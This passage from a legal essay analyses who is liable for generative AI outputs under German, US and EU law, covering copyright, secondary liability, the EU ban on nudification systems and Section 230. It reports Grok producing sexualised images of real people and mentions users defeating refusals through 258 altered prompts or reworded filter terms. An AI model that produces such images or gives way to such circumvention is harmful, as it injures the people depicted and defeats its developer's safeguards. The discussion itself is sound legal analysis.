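Getty won only on certain watermarks from early versions of the model, and for the earliest of these only where people had used Stability's own online services. For two later versions, the judge had no evidence that anyone in the UK had produced a watermark. Getty's experiments could show that the model was capable of producing one, but not how often British users did. Getty's claim that the watermarks had damaged the reputation of its trade marks failed. The judge described her findings as historic and very limited. Getty later got permission to appeal the loss of a different claim, that the model itself is an infringing copy, but that appeal doesn't concern who is responsible for an output.

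### The American rule about who presses the button

American copyright law imposes direct liability even if the copier was not careless. Applied literally, this would make an internet company liable for every copy its machines make automatically. A federal court in California avoided that result in *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A critic of the Church of Scientology had posted its texts to an online discussion group, and the computers of Netcom, an internet provider, had copied and passed them on. The court held that direct liability requires "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when another person merely uses the defendant's system to copy. Lawyers call this the volitional-conduct rule, although it concerns who caused the copy more than who wanted it.

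The rule's most important application is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually known as *Cablevision*. The cable company Cablevision let customers press a record button at home to store a programme on its servers. A federal appeals court held that the customer made the copy, as the owner of a video recorder does. The judges saw a significant difference between asking an employee to make a copy and giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically.

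On this reasoning, a person who asks ChatGPT for the lyrics of "Männer" looks like the copier. The user chooses which work to copy and when, and nobody at OpenAI decides anything about the request. OpenAI could still be liable for encouraging or assisting the user's infringement, but GEMA would then have to prove more, such as knowledge or an intention to encourage copying.

*Cablevision* also contains the best answer to this argument. The court noted that the company chose which channels to offer but not which programmes they broadcast, whereas for video on demand it selected the individual programmes beforehand. In his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), a Supreme Court case about television over the internet, Justice Scalia similarly argued that a video-on-demand service chooses the content, while customers of a self-service copy shop bring their own. A developer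 that has trained its model on a song resembles the video service more than the copy shop.

The resemblance is imperfect, because a developer doesn't choose songs the way a video service chooses films. OpenAI told the Munich court that its main supplier of web data had collected as widely as possible, without focusing on protected works, and that the nine lyrics were a negligible part of the data. An American judge might conclude that nobody had meaningfully selected them. *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a federal appeals decision about photographs on a property website, also allows a claimant to succeed by showing that the defendant controlled the copying beyond the general operation of its site. Training a model that memorises the work seems to go beyond general operation, though *Zillow* did not involve AI.

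Both sides have used these ideas in AI lawsuits. When music publishers sued over song lyrics, Anthropic argued in January 2024 that the publishers had caused the copies themselves by prompting its chatbot Claude for them. The parties later agreed that Anthropic would keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics, so the judge did not have to decide the point when she ruled on a preliminary injunction. Disney and Universal, which sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025, called it a "virtual vending machine" in their complaint. The comparison supports their case because the owner of a vending machine stocks it, while the customer only presses a button.

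In *GEMA v Suno*, the Munich judges applied American law only to the copies Suno made in the United States to train its model. No user was involved in making those copies, so the case did not test the rule.

### How far the comparison with a tool goes

The argument that a chatbot is only a tool is strongest when the user knows exactly what they want. The same system drafts letters, explains tax forms and writes code, and its developer has no particular interest in whether anyone asks for a Grönemeyer song. The user requests the lyrics and knows whether they are for a private singalong or printed T-shirts. We don't say that a photocopier manufacturer copies books, even though it knows that some customers will. If courts treat the developer as the copier, it can also face an injunction over an output it could not have predicted, whereas its liability for helping the user copy would usually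 depend on what it knew.

One way to test this argument is to imagine replacing the machine. A student who photocopies a chapter on a different photocopier gets the same chapter, because the text comes from the book on the glass. A different video recorder would likewise have stored the same programme. But if a chatbot produces song lyrics with its web search switched off, replacing its model could change the output, because the prompt contains only a title and a model that has never learned the words can't supply them. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found such differences when they tested several models on the same books. The user's choice of song explains which lyrics appeared, but the system could produce them only because of its training.

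Suno's business terms also fit badly with the idea that it is a mere tool. Suno grants paying subscribers rights to use the songs they generate, including commercially, whereas a pencil maker doesn't license drawings to its customers. By granting these rights, Suno treats the songs as something it helped make, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the user alone is responsible for them.

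The replacement test favours the developer when the user supplies the protected material. If someone uploads a novel and asks for it in a larger font, any competent system will return the same text, and the user is clearly the one who copied it. The table applies the Munich reasoning to these and other situations, though the courts have decided only the first two.

| What the user did | What the user supplied | What the model supplied | Who is the copier |
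|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the lyrics of a named song | The title | The words | OpenAI, according to the Munich court |
| Entered lyrics, title and style, up to 176 times without changes | The words and the genre | The music | Suno, according to the Munich court |
| Altered a request 258 times until a refusal failed | The opening words and the effort to get past the refusal | The rest of the book | Probably the user |
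| Uploaded a text and asked for it back | The whole text | Only the formatting | Almost certainly the user |

The 258 altered requests in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet are hard to classify under the German approach. The text came from the model, which suggests that the developer is responsible. But the user kept changing the input to defeat a safeguard, which resembles the steering that the judges described in *GEMA v Suno*. The judges wrote only that control *could* pass to a user who provokes an output, so a later court might still hold the developer responsible. It would be sensible to let control pass in this case. Otherwise a developer whose model refuses the request would be as responsible for the output as one whose model complies immediately. The developer would remain responsible for the copy inside the model either way.

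The rulings give less guidance when one company trains a model and another runs it. OpenAI and Suno did both, and the judges relied on both when they found that the companies had control. A publisher that offers a chatbot built on someone else's model runs the service but did not select the training data. The German rule that the copier is whoever technically brings the copy about suggests that the operator is responsible, but the judges' emphasis on data and architecture suggests that the developer is. If someone downloads a model's weights and runs them, the German rule suggests that this person, who may also be the user, is the copier.

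### Whether the prompter gets the credit

If simple prompts leave responsibility with the developer, one might expect that they don't make the user an author either. AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), a February ruling by Munich's local court, reached that result. A man had used an AI system to make three logos for his website, and an acquaintance copied them onto his own. The court found that the logos had no copyright protection.

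Under the court's test, a prompter is an author only if the creative elements of the prompts dominate the output so strongly that the whole is the prompter's own original creation. One logo, which showed a laptop with a law book floating in front of it, came from a two-line description. The man wrote and tested a 1,700-character prompt for another, which showed an envelope in front of a columned building. The judge found most of that prompt too general to determine what the logo would look like and compared it to a written commission for a human designer. The time he had spent on the prompt didn't count because copyright rewards creative choices.

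The third logo showed a handshake and a bell. The man picked one of four suggestions and then asked for changes over several rounds, such as different skin colours and more delicate hands. AG München treated some of these requests as corrections of obvious errors and most of the others as technical or open-ended. Neither the requests nor his choice among the suggestions was enough to make him the author.

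In both the authorship and the infringement cases, the judges concluded that prompts that leave the result open also leave the important decisions to the system. LG München I used the same German word for such prompts, *ergebnisoffen*. Picking one of four images did not make the logo designer an author, and picking the clearest of many recordings did not make GEMA the copier.

Using the same test for authorship and liability would give bad results. A user who spends an afternoon getting past a chatbot's safeguards to obtain an existing novel has created nothing and would fail the authorship test, because the prompts would not dominate the output. If that test also decided liability, the user could never be the copier, however determined the effort. The consequences also differ when nobody qualifies. A logo without an author falls into the public domain, where anyone may use it, but a songwriter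 whose work has been copied would have no one to sue.

A user who qualifies as the author of an output is not necessarily responsible for all of it, because authorship depends on the work as a whole and infringement may concern only a part. Suppose a poet enters an original text into Suno, and the system sets it to the melody of "Forever Young" without being asked. The poet wrote the words but did not choose the tune, so on the Munich court's reasoning Suno is responsible for copying the melody. If the poet had deliberately revised the prompt dozens of times to get that melody, the poet might be the copier, and the claim against Suno for the output would then depend on whether it had encouraged or helped the poet to infringe.

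## When the user wanted the harmful output: the developer's liability for helping

A user who works to obtain an unlawful output is usually the one who commits the wrong. A claim against the developer may then have to rest on secondary liability, for encouraging or assisting the user. American courts developed the main tests in disputes over video recorders, file-sharing software, terrorist propaganda and internet access. These tests mostly concern the developer's purpose, and evidence about the design matters mainly when it reveals that purpose. Under the EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, by contrast, a developer can break the law through bad design alone.

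### From video recorders to file sharing

In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), two film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. They argued that customers infringed copyright by recording television programmes and that Sony had given them the means. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four, holding that a company isn't liable merely for selling copying equipment if the equipment is capable of substantial non-infringing uses. The Betamax had such uses. The big sports leagues and the children's presenter Mr. Rogers did not mind people recording their programmes to watch later, and the Court held that doing this at home was lawful even without permission.

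Ochoa points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority gave three versions of the standard in three consecutive sentences. The strictest requires that people widely use the product for legitimate purposes, while the loosest requires only that the product be capable of such use. A general-purpose chatbot meets even the strictest version, since people use it for letters, homework and code.

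The Supreme Court held in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) that *Sony* did not protect companies that distributed software for swapping music and films, although the software had lawful uses, which a lower court had thought sufficient. The Court explained that under *Sony* a judge may not presume an unlawful purpose from a product's design alone, but a claimant may still prove that purpose with other evidence. A distributor that promotes infringement, through its statements or other active steps, is liable for the infringements that result.

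The Court relied on three facts about Grokster and its co-defendant StreamCast. Both had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had shut down through lawsuits. Neither had tried to develop a filter. Both earned money from advertisements, so their income rose with use of the software. The Court added that the missing filters would not have been enough to make the companies liable without the other evidence. The developer of an image generator that can draw Spider-Man on request therefore faces a much greater risk of liability if its advertisements show Spider-Man.

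### Knowing about the wrong and going on

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned aiding and abetting, a form of secondary liability that extends beyond copyright. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They alleged that the companies knew the group recruited on their services and that the companies' algorithms recommended its material. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. Their algorithms matched all kinds of content with people likely to watch it, and they had given the group no special treatment. A design that singled out the wrongdoers for help would have been much stronger evidence of culpable participation.

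The Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026. Over two years, record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music illegally. Cox's 13-step policy began with warnings and could end with closing the subscriber's account. In those two years, Cox closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but all nine justices ruled for Cox.

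Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them. Under his opinion, a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to infringe with its service, and a copyright owner can prove this intention in only two ways:

- *Inducement*: the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, such as marketing.
- *A service tailored to infringement*: the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

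A company is not liable merely because it knows that people will infringe or fails to stop them. For more than 50 years, appeals courts had held a company liable if it knew of an infringement and contributed substantially to it. Under that rule, a developer that ignored reports of its chatbot reproducing newspaper articles ran a serious risk of liability. After *Cox*, ignoring such reports does not by itself prove that the developer intended the infringement.

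Knowledge may still be necessary for liability, though it isn't sufficient. Thomas modelled the two routes on patent law, where inducement requires the defendant to know that the acts infringe a patent. A defendant who strongly suspects this and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing under patent law, but one who is only careless does not. *Cox* doesn't settle whether the same definition of knowledge applies in copyright.

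Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as another basis for liability. They argued that a court can sometimes infer intent when a company knows that its help is substantially certain to lead to a wrong. They thought Cox lacked that knowledge because a notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer might be anyone in a family, a hospital or a student residence.

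This disagreement could matter more for chatbots than for internet access. A hosted AI service receives the request and produces the answer, and both are linked to an account. If the developer had confirmed that an account was extracting novels and kept serving it, the two justices' reasoning might make the developer liable. The majority's reasoning would not, unless the developer had also encouraged the extraction or offered a tool with no real lawful use.

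Ochoa makes a related objection to the majority opinion. Sony had nothing more to do with a video recorder after selling it, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can end it. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) write in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that the opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", although they warn its critics not to lose sight of the larger picture. The objection has force because, in everyday speech, someone who keeps lending a car to a known getaway driver can hardly deny intending to help.

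### The newspapers drop a claim against OpenAI

The *New York Times* and other newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft partly for helping ChatGPT's users to infringe copyright. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York let that claim proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reported that the *Times* had submitted hundreds of pages of examples and the *Daily News* dozens. Together with widely publicised reports of infringement by users, the examples made it plausible that other people were obtaining articles too. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) reported that when Stein ruled on a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis in December 2025, he still required only that OpenAI should have known about users' infringement.

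*Cox* removed the basis for these claims. OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss them, and the newspapers agreed to drop them. In August 2026, Stein permanently dismissed the claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. The *Times* and the *Daily News* had asked to add new theories of secondary liability against Microsoft. MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026) reports that Stein refused because the newspapers had not justified the late change. He therefore did not decide whether an inducement claim against a chatbot company could succeed.

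Ziff Davis kept slightly more. The judge had put its claims over newer models, including GPT-5, on hold, so he left it free to try again over those models, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The same blog expects most contributory infringement claims to disappear, arguing in *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026) that copyright owners will rarely prove that a technology was made only for infringement when it can also create lawful works.

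The rulings make the argument about who performs the act much more important in the United States. If a judge treats the user as the copier, as *Cablevision* might suggest, the copyright owner must show that the developer is responsible for the user's infringement, and *Cox* has made that hard. A developer that wins both arguments has little liability for the output, and the copyright owner must pursue users, who may be anonymous or unable to pay. The Munich court's approach avoids this result for simple prompts.

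### Where encouragement is easier to prove

The studios suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo, had better evidence than the newspapers. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the studios allege that MiniMax advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" using generated pictures of their superheroes, paid Instagram users to do the same, and continued after the studios sent a letter documenting the infringements. Offit Kurman, a law firm, adds that MiniMax allegedly sponsored tutorials on making content such as Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park.

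On 22 May 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. If the studios prove their allegations about the advertising, it would be an active step to encourage infringement. The judge also let the direct infringement claim proceed. The studios said the videos often contained details, costumes and backgrounds that users had not requested in their prompts. This argument is close to the reasoning about unrequested content in the Munich music cases.

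*Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, decided the same month, concerned help with copying books, not with obtaining outputs. NVIDIA sells a toolkit for building AI models. Authors alleged that it included scripts (small programs) for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit as a whole had many lawful uses, but the judge looked only at the scripts, which the authors said had no purpose except to speed up infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that he also rejected the argument that inducement requires advertising; writing and distributing the scripts could be enough encouragement.

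Whether a court examines the whole product or a single feature could decide many AI cases. Nearly every general-purpose system has substantial lawful uses, but a button labelled "remove watermark" or a preset named after a living illustrator might have few. If other courts follow the NVIDIA ruling, a developer can't protect such a feature merely by including it in a useful product. However, claimants will be tempted to define the feature narrowly, and almost any tool looks unlawful if described only by its unlawful use. The ability to write in the style of a particular novelist, for instance, can also be used for parody and teaching.

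A third ruling is harder to reconcile with *Cox*. A photographer said that Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about copies of his pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the judge let the claim continue because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter had allegedly done nothing. But the Supreme Court treated a failure to act as not enough on its own for liability, so the claim may not survive an appeal. All three decisions came before the claimants had to prove their allegations.

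Midjourney has asked another California court to apply *Cox* in its favour, arguing that Disney and Warner have not alleged any clear encouragement to infringe. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' answer that *Cox* still allows claims over intentional promotion. Midjourney filed its reply on 25 August 2026, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). The outcome should depend on what the company did to promote the studios' characters, not on how many users asked for them.

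Copyright owners can still claim *vicarious liability*, which *Cox* did not address. A company is vicariously liable, even without knowledge or intention, if it can control the infringement and profits directly from it. NVIDIA escaped this claim for the time being because the authors had not shown that it could stop customers from using pirated books or that the dataset attracted customers. The developer of a hosted chatbot has far more control because it can refuse a prompt or close an account. Direct profit is harder to prove. An appeals court had already cleared Cox of vicarious liability because its customers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. A developer that charges a flat subscription for its chatbot has the same defence unless users subscribe because of the infringing material.

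### Grok and the undressed photographs

Copyright precedents fit less well when the harm is to a person in a picture. Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X. Users asked Grok for sexualised versions of photographs of real people, and it produced them. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes a global outcry that year over the resulting nudes. xAI held that users are responsible for the illegal content they create.

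The users were certainly to blame, because they chose the victim, supplied the photograph and wanted the result. But the photograph showed a clothed person, and Grok generated the rest. A system that reliably refused such requests would have returned nothing harmful. Most of the harm was therefore joint, as in the earlier numerical example.

*Cox* is of limited help to xAI here, because the person in a photograph often doesn't own the copyright and would usually sue under other laws, such as those on privacy or intimate images. On a claim for aiding and abetting, xAI could cite *Taamneh* and argue that Grok handles all image requests the same way. The victim could reply that Twitter only carried posts by members of the Islamic State, whereas Grok made the picture itself. That reply supports direct liability, and if a court accepted it, xAI's purpose in building the image tool would matter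 much less.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

The EU responded by amending its AI Act, which regulates AI systems by their risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel prohibition covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* notes that regulators in the United States and Britain have concentrated on the removal of images already posted. The EU ban instead applies to the systems that make them.

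A *provider*, which in the AI Act means whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name, breaks the ban in two situations. In the first, the system's intended purpose is to make such material. The obvious case is an app sold for undressing people in photographs. The test here still concerns purpose, much as in *Grokster*.

The other situation requires no bad purpose at all. A provider may not offer a system if all of the following are true:

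1. Its design, training, capabilities or interface make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
2. A user can get that result without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the material reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abusive accounts. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider must allow for foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards. If a user can defeat a filter by writing "swimsuit made of glass" instead of "naked", the provider will struggle to show that the filter is adequate.

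The ban on using such systems still depends on purpose. A *deployer* breaks it only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material, whether or not this requires getting past good safeguards. Someone who uses a badly protected image editor for holiday photographs doesn't break the ban, and neither does someone who gets a prohibited image by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager at home who uses a system to undress a classmate in a photograph is therefore not covered by this ban, though other laws, including criminal law, may apply.

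The table compares the evidence that matters for a developer under *Cox* and under the EU ban. The two rules cover different harms, so no single output is likely to test both.

| What the developer did | US copyright law after *Cox* | EU ban on intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised the unlawful use | Strong evidence of inducement | Strong evidence of the intended purpose |
| Built a tool with no real lawful use | Tailored to infringement | Probably the intended purpose |
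| Released a general tool without filters | Supports other evidence, but not enough alone | Unlawful if the images are foreseeable and easy to reproduce |
| Ignored reports of misuse | Probably not enough alone | Evidence that the safeguards are inadequate |
| Added a filter that users easily defeat | Evidence against an intention to encourage infringement | Inadequate if the provider could foresee how |

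If another system behaved as Grok did, its provider could not defend itself by blaming the users, because it must plan for their misuse. A regulator would test whether ordinary requests produced nude images and whether the safeguards stopped them. The AI Act's maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National law still governs the victim's compensation.

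The ban has gaps, and its scope is partly unclear. It doesn't cover a picture of a woman in a bikini if her intimate parts stay hidden and no sexual activity appears, however humiliating she finds it. The ban sets no numerical threshold for "reproducible", so it is unclear whether one success in 176 attempts would count. It is also hard to apply to downloadable models. If a user must retrain the model to remove its refusals, that looks like a significant technical modification, but switching off a separate filter in a settings file probably isn't one.

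AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), published during the negotiations, argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable for misuse by others or for jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's refusals). It raised particular concern about open-source developers. The final text partly addresses this concern, since it takes account of how the provider released the system and requires only reasonable corrections. It does not excuse all jailbreaks. If it did, the law would achieve little, because a provider could leave a working trick unfixed while users shared it.

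### What a filter costs and who pays for it

The case for protecting developers from liability for misuse starts with the harm that liability could do to legitimate users. If the studios had won in 1984, they might have kept the video recorder from people who only wanted to record a football match and watch it after work. In *Cox*, a stricter rule could have led to a whole household losing its internet connection because of one member's downloads. An AI developer cannot be sure what a user intends, so it may respond to liability by having its system refuse anything that looks suspicious. The developer loses only one request when that happens, but the novelist, doctor or teacher who made it loses useful help.

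Suppose an image service receives a million editing requests a day, and 2,000 of them aim to undress a real person. A filter that stops 95% of these and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the others would prevent 1,900 abusive images and block 4,990 innocent requests. These figures are invented, but when abuse is rare, even an accurate filter often refuses more innocent requests than abusive ones. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone whose beach photograph the filter rejects can use another program, but the woman in a fake nude may never get every copy removed.

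Immunity also has a drawback, because the developer is often the only party that can prevent such images cheaply and on a large scale. The victim doesn't know about the request until it is too late, and the user wants the image. If the developer bears none of the loss, it has little financial reason to pay for a filter or refuse paying customers. Sotomayor and Jackson criticised *Cox* on this ground, saying that internet providers no longer face a realistic prospect of liability, whatever they know and whether or not they act. The majority even counted Cox's warnings and suspensions in its favour, although the company had closed few accounts. A developer could conclude that it should have a visible policy but needn't spend money making it effective.

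The EU's approach suits nude images because a system can often recognise them and few people have a lawful reason to make one of a stranger. Copyright infringement is harder to filter because a parody, a licensed quotation and a pirated verse may contain the same words, and whether each is lawful can depend on a contract or purpose that the developer never sees. A duty to prevent every infringing output would therefore lead developers to block much more lawful work, which is a good reason to require some proof of fault. It is a weaker reason to define intention as narrowly as *Cox* does, since a developer that has confirmed a particular abuse can often stop it without restricting anyone else.

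## When platform immunity ends because the service helped make the content

*Cox* concerned copyright, so it doesn't protect a company whose chatbot accuses a stranger of fraud. American internet companies usually defend against such claims with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects a website from liability for what other people post on it, unless the website helped create the content. This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot's answer, because the user asks for it and the company's model writes it. European law exempts hosts on similar terms, and German courts have disagreed about the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results.

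### What Section 230 protects

In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a customer's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. A service that screened nothing would have been safer from liability. Congress removed that incentive a year later with Section 230, which says that an online service may not be treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The victim can still sue the person who wrote the message.

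Crowell's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) lists the three things a defendant must show:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app.
2. The claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied that information.

Most AI disputes depend on the last of these. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content, a definition that Baran, Kim and Halberstadter discuss in their analysis of AI-written advertising. Because of the words "in part", a website and its user can both be providers of the same post, and the website then loses its immunity even if the post was the user's idea. Even without immunity, the website is liable only if the claimant proves the underlying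 claim, such as defamation or fraud.

Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it played no part in the newspapers' copyright claims against OpenAI.

### Drop-down menus and an empty box

Every website contributes something to its users' posts, even if it only sets the typeface. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court for the western states decided what kind of contribution makes a website lose its immunity. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. Before subscribers could use the site, they had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, as well as what they would accept in a roommate. They chose their answers from menus that the company had written. Two housing groups argued that this broke housing discrimination laws.

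The court held that Roommates.com had no immunity for these answers. The site had written the questions, limited the possible answers and refused service to anyone who didn't reply. It then used the answers to decide which listings each subscriber could see. Under the court's *material contribution* test, a website helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

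The same page had an empty box for additional comments, where some subscribers said which races or religions they would not live with. Roommates.com had not asked for these preferences and published the comments as written, so it kept its immunity for them.

The judges also explained how the test applies to editing. A website that corrects the spelling of a defamatory message keeps its immunity. If it deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a painting, it has created the libel and loses the immunity.

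A site can offer multiple-choice answers and still keep its immunity. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), the same court had protected a dating site on which somebody built a fake profile of an actress, partly from multiple-choice answers. That site's questions didn't call for anything unlawful, whereas Roommates.com required information that the housing groups said it could not ask for. Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, when the court decided that the housing laws did not apply to the choice of a roommate. The conduct for which it had lost immunity was therefore lawful.

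### Which of the two a prompt box resembles

Like a comments box, a prompt box is empty, the user can type anything in it, and the company doesn't require any particular answer. Baran and colleagues similarly argue that a platform's generative tool should qualify for immunity because its output depends on what the user enters and it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful.

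A chatbot differs from the text box on Roommates.com because the site published what subscribers typed, while a chatbot's reader sees what the model wrote in reply. Working the same way for everyone isn't enough for immunity either, since the menus on Roommates.com did that and the site still wasn't immune for them. A better test is whether what the model added to the prompt makes the output unlawful. The table applies this test to invented examples.

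| What the user asked for | What the system added | Likely result under *Roommates.com* |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in the user's own false accusation | Correct spelling | Immunity |
| The exact words of a review on another website | A choice of which review to show | Probably immunity |
| A more persuasive version of the user's false accusation | New wording and perhaps new details | Depends on whether the additions are themselves defamatory |
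| Information about a named person | An invented criminal conviction | No immunity |

Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have both said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces. Their opinion doesn't bind judges, and it is too broad for the spelling example. It fits the invented conviction, because no other person supplied that claim. The persuasive rewrite is harder, and a judge in California has had to consider something similar.

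### The advertising copy that Meta's tool wrote

Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram and offers advertisers software to improve it. The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued the company after fraudsters used his image in fake investment advertisements. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. According to the law firm Finnegan, the judge refused because Meta had helped determine how the advertisements looked and had provided tools that increased users' engagement with them. This is a broad reading of material contribution, because a brighter background may help a fraud succeed without making the advertisement's promise any more false.

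The investors in *Bouck v. Meta* went further, alleging that fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and pictures to go with an advertiser's message. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) describes a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap share, here China Liberal Education Holdings, and then sell their own holdings. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram led investors to groups on WhatsApp, which Meta also owns. In one advertisement, the businessman Kevin O'Leary appeared to promote a private group for stock tips, according to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026).

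On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to give Meta immunity. He imagined a fraudster asking for an advertisement that promises enormous weekly returns. Meta's tool might add a line for people "tired of living paycheck to paycheck" and offer them a "proven system". The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced those words without the fraudster's request, but he considered them Meta's creation all the same. He thought the investors' allegations were stronger than Forrest's because a tool that writes an advertisement's text does more than improve the advertisement's appearance.

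His example supports him better than a vaguer one would have, because "proven system" is a false claim of fact that the fraudster in the example never made. If the tool had only shortened the fraudster's own promise, Meta's contribution to the deception would have been slight. A court needs to compare the advertiser's input with the finished advertisement to tell these situations apart. The investors did not have to produce either one yet, because the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss.

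Seeborg decided a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day and reached the opposite result. The plaintiffs were financial professionals whom advertisements had falsely shown endorsing Chinese penny stocks, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026). They complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, but not that its AI had helped to write them. The judge held that the fraudsters alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and to lie about their endorsement, so Meta kept its immunity. He dismissed the complaint but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. Since both cases had the same judge and the same type of fraud, the difference in outcome seems to have depended on whether the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had helped to write the advertisements.

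Baran and colleagues object that Seeborg went further than he had to. He could have found only that Meta contributed materially to the fraudsters' advertisements, as in *Forrest*. By calling the words Meta's own creation, he may have exposed platforms to direct claims such as false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that doesn't require intent. A company that merely aids a fraud is usually liable only if it knew about the fraud. Either finding defeats immunity, but the choice between them could greatly affect liability afterwards, so the reasoning in *Bouck* is more worrying for developers of writing tools than the result.

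Seeborg also considered what Meta knew. Meta screens advertisements with software, and it argued that no employee had looked at these. The judge answered that even a quick look would have aroused suspicion and that Meta had chosen to leave the screening to software. Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows Section 230 closely, argues in his blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge skipped the hard question of when a company knows what its software has processed. The criticism is fair, because a program can scan a sentence without being programmed to recognise fraud. But if only human attention counted as knowledge, a company could avoid knowledge by employing nobody to look.

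### Why the investors lost anyway

Meta won the case on 11 June 2026 because of the argument the investors had used to defeat Section 230, that Meta helped to write the false advertisements. Seeborg held that this argument made their lawsuit one about Meta's false statements to people who bought shares, which the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 barred. That federal statute prohibits most large class actions under state law over false statements connected with buying shares. If the statements had made no difference to the purchases, the claims would have failed for that reason instead.

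The investors could in theory sue under federal securities law, but Goldman doubts they will because the requirements for a complaint are so demanding. On 17 July, another judge on the same court dismissed two similar cases over different shares.

This obstacle applies only to securities claims. Someone who bought a useless medicine because of an AI-written advertisement would not face it, so the March ruling on immunity remains useful to other claimants. However, the ruling doesn't bind other judges, and no court examined evidence of what Meta's tool had written.

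### The trouble with "shaping"

Eric Goldman thinks *Bouck* may mean that Section 230 doesn't cover anything new that a model produces, as opposed to material it repeats word for word from its sources or its user. He is much more critical of some judges' statements that a website loses immunity by contributing to or "shaping" the content. His blog post *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* calls this exception nonsensical and illogical, and gives an example from Texas. A man had republished a news report about a local politician under a headline accusing the politician of a dishonourable discharge from the police. The appeals court denied him immunity on the record before it, and added in a footnote that anyone who "contributes to and shapes" the content has no immunity.

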